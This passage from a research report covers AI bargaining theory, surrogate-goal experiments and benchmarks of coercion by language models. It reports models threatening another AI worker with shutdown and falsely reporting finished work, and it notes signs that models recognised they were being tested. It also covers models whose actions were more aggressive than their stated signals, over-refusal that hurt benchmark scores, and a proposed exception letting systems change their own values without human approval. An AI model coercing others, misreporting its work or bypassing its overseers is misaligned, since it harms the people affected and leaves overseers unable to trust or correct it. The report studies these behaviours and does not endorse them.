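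An agent could raise its demands against only the other participants in the agreement, or against everyone because it expects most others to participate. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a separate condition to rule out each behavior.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known, before choosing its demand, that the other side would not take part. In the table, each agent would demand 50 if it knew in advance that the other would not take part.

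| How the agent behaves | Demand if the other takes part | Demand if the other does not | Participation independence | Foreknowledge independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises its demand | 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Raises it for everyone | 60 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Raises it only for those who take part | 60 | 50 | No | No |

The argument for participation independence is that if an agent meets this condition, the other side cannot weaken its own bargaining position by taking part, and so has no reason to stay out.

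The argument for foreknowledge independence is less settled. Suppose the agent that demands 60 from everyone meets one that demands 50 and takes no part in such agreements. Their demands clash and they fight a real war, although the first agent would have demanded 50 and reached a deal if it had not counted on a milder outcome. A developer who builds an AI system to rely on these agreements could therefore cause the kind of conflict they are meant to prevent. The Center has not decided whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and plans to look for realistic cases in which requiring it would make a difference.

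### When agents choose to take part

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, looked for conditions under which each agent would take part for its own benefit. They studied players who submit programs that can read each other. Each player starts with whatever program it would otherwise have used and places it inside a "renegotiation program", which works as follows:

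1. If the other player has not submitted a renegotiation program, it follows the original program.
2. Otherwise, it works out what would happen if both original programs played each other.
3. If both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement on that result, it carries out its part of the improvement.
4. If they don't, it acts as the original program would have.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to do worse by using a renegotiation program, because either the players find an improvement or the result is the same as it would have been without the program. If players also prefer to renegotiate when they expect it to make no difference, all of them will use renegotiation programs. The proof doesn't assume that players predict each other correctly, so it covers overconfident players whose demands clash.

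The main assumption is that no agent expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. If two programs don't renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would have treated the original program that the other contains. This seems reasonable, because a renegotiation program that finds no improvement acts just like the original. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents might avoid studying each other closely for fear of exploitation, and rely on crude signs instead. An agent that knows only that its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements might infer that it can safely demand more.

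The players must also commit simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and read each other's programs exactly. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the result doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but it hasn't checked this carefully. Exact reading is harder to achieve, because an agent has to verify what its opponent would have done in a situation that never arose. As earlier sections explained, nobody can currently do this with a large neural network. A surrogate goal might avoid the difficulty if the other side could simply check that the agent has the goal and full control over the decision.

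### Choosing among improvements

Several safe Pareto improvements may be available, and each side may insist on a different one. A might propose replacing war with a lottery that gives A a 70% chance of winning, its true odds in a war, while B proposes one that gives A 62%. Both sides prefer either lottery to war, but A gets 8 more on average from the first. If neither gives way, they still go to war.

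DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program specifies a set of results it would accept. If A would accept any odds of at least 65% and B any odds up to 72%, their sets overlap and they can settle on odds between 65% and 72%. Each set can depend on the other side's program, so a player can accept a modest result from a stubborn opponent without giving up a better one from a more flexible opponent.

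Under assumptions like those above, they proved that players are willing to use sets that guarantee each player at least its worst payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. In the game with demands of 60 and 40, this minimum is 40, which a player gets by giving in completely. An agent can offer its opponent this much with little risk of encouraging it to hold out, because the opponent could have had 40 anyway.

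The guarantee is weaker when more is at stake in the bargaining. If each side can demand the whole 100, surrendering is worth 0, so the guarantee only rules out results worse than that. It would add nothing in the example where war gives A 60 and B 20, but it would matter a great deal if war would leave both sides with −200.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also thinks the method needs repair. The method offers the minimum to any opponent that uses a program of the same general type, however aggressively that opponent renegotiates, so the opponent has little to lose by being aggressive. Making the offer depend on the opponent's behaviour seems to solve this, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

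Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often safe Pareto improvements exist and how often players would disagree about which to use. They generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine moves per player. One method they tested gives representatives new instructions, as in the story of the desert. In another, the players bind themselves to real actions that depend on the result of a symbolic game, then play that game, for example by writing moves on paper. They can also agree to pay each other amounts that depend on the result.

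| Method | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Games in which each player prefers a different one and both can gain |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Symbolic game | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Symbolic game with payments | 46.3% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but in 33% of all games they allow only one player to gain. The other player loses nothing but has no reason of its own to sign the agreement. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they would work.

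Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found a way to involve an outsider. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken play the game on paper and agree that if the result is a crash, both will really swerve. Swerving gives them a total of 4, which they must hand to the outsider, so a crash on paper is still worth 0 to each driver and they have no reason to play differently. The outsider expects a crash one time in four and pays 1 in advance for the right to the money. The drivers share this payment, so each averages 2 instead of 1.5. They don't need to agree on how likely a crash is, because only the outsider is betting on it. But the scheme requires that the outsider has no influence over how they play and that they don't adjust their play to raise the price.

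### Early commitments that rule improvements out

An agent can use these methods only if no earlier action has ruled them out. An AI system that has irrevocably committed to launching a real attack whenever someone refuses its demands cannot later switch to a simulated one.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, a surviving system could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the system would have to judge whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and whether consulting a human was impossible, and a system with bad values might misuse that freedom.

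Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal dislikes having threats against that goal carried out, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If its principal sets the demands first, knowing that any threats will later target a surrogate goal, the principal has less reason to keep them moderate.

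### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can treat a threat to burn money exactly as it would treat an ordinary threat. They used 101 scenarios, and GPT-4 drafted most of the text. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its online directory. The company threatens to spend a certain sum of money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same sum in the surrogate version.

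The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples in which responses to surrogate threats matched the usual responses to ordinary ones. The third split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one in the second conversation and responded to the new version in the third. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

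Separating the conversations matters because a model that knows that no real harm will follow may be less willing to give in. In the third conversation, the model sees only what looks like an ordinary threat.

To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each threat. For each scenario, they compared how often the model normally gave in to the ordinary threat with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat once it had the surrogate goal. They squared the difference and averaged the result over all the scenarios. A perfect surrogate goal would score zero, and a difference of about 3 percentage points in every scenario would score 0.001. With only 20 responses per threat, chance alone could produce a score as high as 0.025, so they corrected for this.

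Fine-tuning matched the normal responses best, the three-step method was almost as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. But fine-tuning had larger side effects. The researchers measured these in 1,216 scenarios where nobody had made a threat but the model could prevent money from burning. For instance, an agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The last column shows roughly how much the chance of preventing the burning changed.

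| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |

The simple prompt also made some models worse at unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did not. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers concluded that the three-step method was best overall, but when they used it with GPT-3.5, the model refused to rewrite so many of the threats that they got usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

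All these models are now old, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for current models. The researchers also had to adjust the models' normal behaviour before testing, because some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones.

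More importantly, no threatener in the experiment chose which threat to make. The results show that a model can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but not that this would persuade anyone to threaten the surrogate goal. A threatener would first need evidence that the agent behaves this way. The three-step method may make such evidence easier to get, because the code that separates the conversations is short enough to inspect, although the model inside it is not.

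The target of a real threat also has options besides giving in or refusing. A business facing a hostile advertising campaign could prepare positive advertisements of its own, but it would have no similar defense against someone burning their own money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract from an agent with each kind of threat.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda

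In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk aims to promote "differential progress on cooperative commitments", with a focus on safe Pareto improvements. It expects capable AI systems to use them even without its help. But it doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on, because a conflict between such systems could be so destructive. AI systems may become more capable in general without reasoning carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and an early mistake could be permanent.

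#### Tests of current models

The Center plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It also wants to test whether models suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help, and look for relevant information before making a high-stakes decision. Other tests will cover failures of understanding, such as not recognising a safe Pareto improvement from its definition, rejecting one because of a mistake about the other side's incentives, or being too confident about questions that experts still dispute.

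The tests will start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to sub-agents, then to more realistic simulations. The Center will also try easy remedies, such as giving a model reading material on the subject. It expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining scenarios, and doesn't know how well results from today's models will apply to future ones. If it learns little from the tests, it will put more effort into the other parts of the agenda.

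#### The pitch to AI companies

The Center is also preparing a case for technical staff who make decisions about training and deployment. It will ask them to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where this takes little effort, rather than to make expensive changes to how they train models. It hopes to give them examples of mistakes by leading models and a checklist of decisions that could rule out such improvements. One simple suggestion might be to include good explanations of the subject in training data.

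While the theory is unfinished, it makes sense to ask companies only to keep the option of using surrogate goals open, which they can do without resolving the theory's open questions. A company that built surrogate goals into its products today would have to decide which goal to use, how to make threateners believe in it and when to fix the agent's demands, and nobody has settled these questions.

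#### Directing AI research help

The third part of the agenda applies differential progress to research. AI systems are likely to speed up many kinds of research, and the Center wants work on safe Pareto improvements to benefit early. It has found that current models are useful for some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts, even when given a lot of background material.

The Center is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can delegate to AI models. The tasks include finding places where a document confuses two similar concepts, telling strong objections from merely plausible ones, and reproducing the Center's unpublished results. Unpublished results are useful because a model cannot have seen them in its training data. The Center also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle errors, and to prepare well-defined questions to hand over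 to models as they improve.

It treats sabotage by AI systems as less of a concern for this work than for some other areas of research, because even a system with bad values would gain from avoiding a destructive conflict. This assumes that the system recognizes the gain and doesn't want the conflict.

#### How the work could backfire

The Center warns that trying to make AI systems keep these options open could have large, harmful side effects, even if keeping them open is good. Its main example is a system that becomes so reluctant to commit that it puts off commitments that would have supported a safe Pareto improvement. For instance, a model that had learned to distrust all irreversible steps might delay adopting a surrogate goal until after it had fixed its demands, which may be too late. The Center therefore concentrates on narrow, unmistakable errors rather than trying to change how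 models bargain in general. It says it still needs to think more about how to limit these side effects.

A company that trained models to do well on the benchmark might improve their conceptual reasoning in general, which could help with harmful work as much as with this research. For now, the Center plans to use the benchmark internally and not to offer it to AI companies as a training target.

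## Measuring what AI agents can do and tend to do with threats

Measuring differential progress requires tracking how fast both cooperative and coercive abilities improve. Suppose a new training method raises the total that pairs of agents gain from bargaining by 10%. If it also raises what each agent can extort from a weaker partner by 2%, it has helped cooperation more than coercion, but if it raises that amount by 30%, it has helped coercion more. A developer who measures only the joint gains will report the same success in both cases.

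### Capability and propensity

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks its grant applicants to distinguish what a system can do, its capabilities, from what it tends to do, its propensities. A model that never threatens anyone may be very good at it when told to, and a model that threatens constantly may do it badly. Here are two invented models:

| | Makes threats when nobody asks it to | Gets its way when it makes a threat |
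|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0% of negotiations | 60% of the time |
| **Model B** | 80% of negotiations | 10% of the time |

Whether Model A or Model B is more dangerous depends on who is using it. Without instructions to make threats, Model A coerces nobody, while Model B succeeds at coercion in about 8% of its negotiations. If an extortionist tells them to threaten everyone, Model A succeeds 60% of the time and Model B 10%.

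Training a model against making threats lowers its tendency to make them but may leave its ability to do so unchanged, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to undo that training. If a model scores high on ability, that is a reason to control who can use it and which commitment devices it can access.

Capability is also harder to measure than propensity. Researchers can estimate a model's propensity by watching what it does in ordinary conditions, but to measure its capability they have to get its best effort. A model that fails to extort money in a test may be unable to do it or just unwilling.

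### The Uppsala project

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, leads a project called *AI Coercive Capabilities: Concepts and Measurements*. The Cooperative AI Foundation is funding it with 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly £50,000) for 2025–2026. The grant is about a third of the foundation's median and was the first awarded in a track for early-career researchers. Hatz also leads a working group on AI and nuclear disarmament. Uppsala University's *International AI Governance* page lists Allan Dafoe as one of the group's advisers.

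The case for the grant is that the abilities behind coercion are dual-use. Hatz set out to develop practical ways to measure these abilities and to model the risks at different levels of ability.

The modelling matters because harm need not rise in proportion to ability. In the threat game described earlier, the target pays 40 once it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real. An agent that raises this estimate from 10% to 35% still collects nothing, while one that raises it from 35% to 45% collects 40 every time. Real targets differ in their fear and doubt, which would smooth out the jump, but a small gain on a test could still increase harm much more at some levels of ability than at others.

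### Threats against an unhelpful colleague

Manager Coercion Bench, released in July 2026, measures models' propensity to coerce. The model being tested works at a data-analytics company and needs a small piece of work, such as a tidied data file or meeting notes, from another AI worker called Atlas. Nobody else can do the work, and Atlas always politely declines. The model can write to Atlas again, report that the work is done, or report that it has failed. Its instructions don't tell it to apply pressure.

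The researchers placed each message on a ladder with nine rungs. The first is a plain request and the top two are threats to Atlas's standing or existence. In the standard version, the model can see the ladder and labels its own messages. In another version, the ladder is hidden and a separate model labels the messages. Six models each attempted ten tasks three times, with at most 12 turns per conversation.

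| Version of the test | Models | Conversations with a threat to Atlas's existence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Four from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek | 89 of 120 |
| Standard | Two from Anthropic | 1 of 60 |
| Hidden ladder, model presented as Atlas's peer | The same four | 109 of 240 |
| Hidden ladder, model presented as Atlas's manager | The same four | 166 of 240 |
| Explicit instruction not to coerce | All six | None |

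Behavior differs widely between developers, but the comparison is complicated because Atlas was nearly always Claude Haiku 4.5, itself an Anthropic model. Grok and Gemini were no gentler when Atlas was a copy of themselves, which suggests that it matters little whether the models are related. But the researchers did not report testing the Anthropic models with a different model as Atlas.

Coercion and lying did not always occur together. DeepSeek's model threatened to have Atlas shut down in nearly every conversation but never falsely reported that the work was done. When the researchers removed the option of reporting failure, Grok and Gemini each falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. When that option was available, Grok never falsely reported success and Gemini did so once.

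Some of these messages may not be threats in Schelling's sense. In the scenario, Atlas faces decommissioning if it fails to perform. A model that tells Atlas this could be describing what will happen anyway, which would make the message a warning. A fuller test would record whether the model claims it will itself cause the harm.

The benchmark also cannot measure how good a model is at coercion, because Atlas declines whatever the model writes and a clumsy threat gets the same score as a skillful one. The researchers designed the scenario to bring out coercion, so 89 in 120 is not an estimate of how often these models make threats in ordinary use. They have since tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and post the results on a public leaderboard.

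### Nuclear crises

In the office scenario, only one side can apply pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and notified only that model.

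At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95% of games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated the strike or final warning it had chosen.

The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, matching 84% of its low-level signals. In the middle of the range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions were more aggressive than its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

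These threats seldom made the opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which the opponent's next move was known. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of actual uses of tactical weapons or worse. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, in about 7% of moves.

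The 25% alone doesn't show how well the models coerce. We would also need to know how often opponents de-escalate when nobody has made a nuclear threat, and to account for the models' tendency to make such threats when a crisis is already getting worse. If opponents would otherwise have backed down 10% of the time, the threats worked quite well, but if they would have done so 40% of the time, the threats backfired.

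GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Without a deadline, its opponents rated its resolve as highly credible more often than any other model's, but they expected it to show restraint, so they were not deterred from escalating. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike on the 19th. A test without a deadline would have made this model look harmless. However, only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

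Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from the three games that models played against themselves.

| Players | Credibility | First reached the nuclear level | Game ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against itself | High | Turn 4 | Turn 7 |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | Turn 6 | Turn 40 |
| Gemini against itself | Low | Turn 1 | Turn 9 |

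The low-credibility pair reached the nuclear level first, and one of the two high-credibility pairs played the longest of the three games. We cannot tell from these games whether credible agents are more or less likely to fight.

### Greenland

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested how far the description of a dispute affects what models do in it. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Each game lasted five rounds, and each player chose one of eight actions per round. Four of these counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threatening to leave an alliance.

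| How the prompt framed the dispute | Share of moves that escalated |
|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | 10.7% |
| American coercion as a real possibility | 28.6% |
| International law and Greenland's right to self-determination | 10.9% |

All eight models became more escalatory under the coercive framing, though by very different amounts. On an index that combines escalation, lies and broken norms, scores rose by 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 0.183 for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

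The data have a serious problem, because the main results appear to include mock games. Adl and Williams label only 2,185 of the 3,615 game files as real calls to the models. They label 1,160 as the output of a mock program that stood in for the models, and 270 as uncertain. They base their main results on the English games because no game in Danish or Chinese is labelled real. But the 2,572 English games include 317 labelled mock and 70 labelled uncertain. The English sample has 77,137 moves, which is exactly what all 2,572 games would supply at 30 moves each, less the 23 moves that the researchers excluded. The real games alone would supply at most 65,550.

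So about 15% of the games behind the main result may not involve the models at all. If these games are spread evenly over the framings, they cannot account for the whole effect. Even if every move in them escalated under the coercive framing and none did at baseline, escalation in the real games would still rise by about 3 percentage points. That is much less than 18 points, and the researchers would have to rerun the analysis on only the real games to find the actual size of the effect.

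Failed calls are another source of error. When a model did not respond, the software entered a cooperative offer on its behalf. This happened at least once in about a fifth of the English games, and the main results appear to include those games.

This problem seriously weakens one of the paper's more striking findings. The United States won concessions without coercion in 58 games, and Adl and Williams describe a "playbook" that DeepSeek's model used to do so. If the finding is real, it would be useful evidence of a model winning concessions through offers alone. But 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Chinese, and no games in those languages are labelled real.

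The escalation score pools all six roles, so it would be hard to interpret even with clean data. American pressure on Denmark counts as escalation, and so does a Danish military build-up in response. A model that coerces its neighbours could therefore get the same score as one that firmly resists coercion.

### Ability or obedience?

These three tests mainly show how models respond to a description of their situation. In the office scenario, one instruction not to coerce eliminated threats to Atlas's existence, so those threats did not come from a fixed drive. In the Greenland games, a legal framing returned escalation to about its baseline.

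The prompts in the nuclear games contained even stronger cues. They assigned each leader a personality, and one of them was "unpredictable". In one scenario, the prompt described the rising power's opportunity as one that might not come again. A model that acts unpredictably or seizes the opportunity may simply be playing its assigned part. Payne presents the models' contrasting styles as strategic personalities, but the prompts could explain some of those styles.

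The same difficulty arises when models receive threats. In their tests of surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues instructed a model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones, such as a protester's threat to stop watering houseplants. This suited their purpose, which was to compare two kinds of threat, but how often such a model gives in is weak evidence of how it would respond without those instructions.

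Knowing that a model will follow instructions to make threats still matters for safety, because an extortionist will give it such instructions too. But a model's willingness to make a threat doesn't show that it can do so effectively.

If the tests measured a general tendency to coerce, a developer's models should behave similarly in all three. They don't.

| Developer | Office scenario: average highest rung out of nine | Nuclear crises: games with tactical nuclear use | Greenland: rise in the index under coercive framing |
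|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 3 (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8) | 86% (Sonnet 4) | 0.015 (Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 7 or higher (GPT-5.2) | 64% (GPT-5.2) | 0.070 (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 7 or higher (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.080 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Anthropic's models were the mildest towards Atlas and the least affected by the coercive framing, yet an older one used tactical nuclear weapons in a larger share of its games than either rival did. Changes in Anthropic's training since then may explain this difference. But GPT-5.2 took part in both of the first two tests, and its behaviour also varied. It was passive in nuclear crises without a deadline, but it threatened Atlas after a few turns over a piece of office work. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model tested in one setting will have the same propensity in another.

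To measure an agent's ability to use threats, researchers have to count the deals its threats destroy as well as the demands they win. Suppose an agent gets 50 out of 100 on average when it makes no threats. When it threatens its partner, the partner gives in 60% of the time and the agent gets 75. The rest of the time the deal fails and the agent gets nothing. With threats, the agent gets its way in most negotiations, but its average falls to 45.

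### Do the models know it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because it can see that nobody will get hurt. The measured propensity could therefore be too low or too high.

There is some evidence for the second possibility in Manager Coercion Bench. DeepSeek's was the only one of the six models whose full reasoning the researchers could read. As a manager, it showed signs of recognising a test in 10 of 30 conversations, and in those conversations it tended to reach the top of the ladder. The researchers could not rule out that this recognition encouraged coercion. When they presented the model as Atlas's peer, it recognised the test in only 4 of 30 conversations but threatened Atlas almost as often, so recognition cannot be the whole explanation. (With so few conversations, the drop from 10 to 4 could also be chance.)

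The nuclear games were obviously simulations. The models saw numbers for how much territory they held and knew which turn they were on. GPT-5.2 wrote of forcing a halt "before Turn 20". Its willingness to launch a strike near the deadline may show only that it understood how the game ended. A person might do the same in a board game and still be very unlikely to start a war.

Models may recognise that a test is only an exercise. One way to deal with this is to compare them with people in the same exercise, who also know that it isn't real. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour. Those models are now old, so the comparison is worth repeating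 with new ones. Another way is to disguise the purpose of a test, so that a model that recognises the test still cannot tell which behaviour the researchers are measuring.

### Words and binding commitments

No model in these three tests could bind itself to carry out a threat. Models in the office scenario never had to act on what they told Atlas. In the nuclear games, models could send a signal without penalty and lost only some credibility if they abandoned it. Payne found that the models often reasoned about commitment (Claude did so in 85% of games), but they had no way to make a binding one.

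This limits what we can infer from the results about the main worry, that better commitment devices will make threats work. A threatener without a commitment device usually has to bluff or rely on its reputation. Models that are bad at this might do much better with a smart contract that punishes refusal automatically, or they might do worse if both sides lock in incompatible demands. The contract experiments described earlier did not test binding threats either, because they bound models only to agreements that the parties had accepted.

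Counting threatening words can also miss coercion. Adl and Williams describe one game in which Mistral's model, playing the United States, escalated as far as any player in the games they examined closely, while justifying each step in legal language and telling few lies. Software that only scanned its messages for threats or falsehoods might have found little wrong. Payne's method of recording signals and actions separately is better here because it can reveal an agent that talks calmly while preparing an attack.

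### Comparing cooperation and coercion in one model

To tell whether a training method favours cooperation, researchers need both scores for the same model on comparable tasks, which none of these tests provides. Scores from unrelated tests are hard to combine. For example, a version of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than full cooperation would have given it in the contract experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, but it lost eight of its twelve games against other models in Payne's nuclear crises. These results could mean that the model bargains well and threatens badly, or only that contract games are very different from nuclear war games.

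*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) comes a little closer because it labels cooperative and coercive behaviour in the same negotiation. The labels for each round cover behaviours such as abandoning an agreement, recovering from a misunderstanding, appealing to fairness and using threatening language. A statement counts as threatening only if the agent uses a bad consequence to put pressure on its partner. For example, an agent might say that unless its partner leaves it a certain resource, it will take everything and cancel the round for both of them. Neutrally explaining that taking too much cancels the round does not count. But the labels only record what agents do, so they don't measure how well agents could cooperate or coerce if they tried.

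A better test could use the same commitment device for promises and threats. A promise to hold fire in the border war's Prisoner's Dilemma is credible if it is backed by a deposit of more than 2, and a threat in the threat game is credible if the deposit is more than 10. Researchers could put a model in both situations, tell it to secure a ceasefire in one and extort money in the other, and let it choose the size of the deposit and the conditions for losing it. A simple program could play the other side and respond only to credible commitments, so that the score would not depend on how another model happened to behave. A third version, with no instruction to cooperate or extort, would measure the model's propensity to do either.

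If cooperative training raised the model's score on promises much more than its score on threats, that would be evidence of differential progress on this skill. Researchers would need to make the two tasks equally hard and vary the stories and numbers so that the model could not memorise the answers.

A good test of coercive skill would be dual-use, since anyone who can score extortion automatically can also train a model to get better at it. Payne has published the code for the nuclear games, but doing so carries less risk because winning them takes much more than skill at making threats. The makers of a more precise test could publish models' scores and keep the scenarios private, as the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to do with its benchmark, at least for now. But outsiders would then find it harder to check the results, and the Greenland data show why such checks matter.
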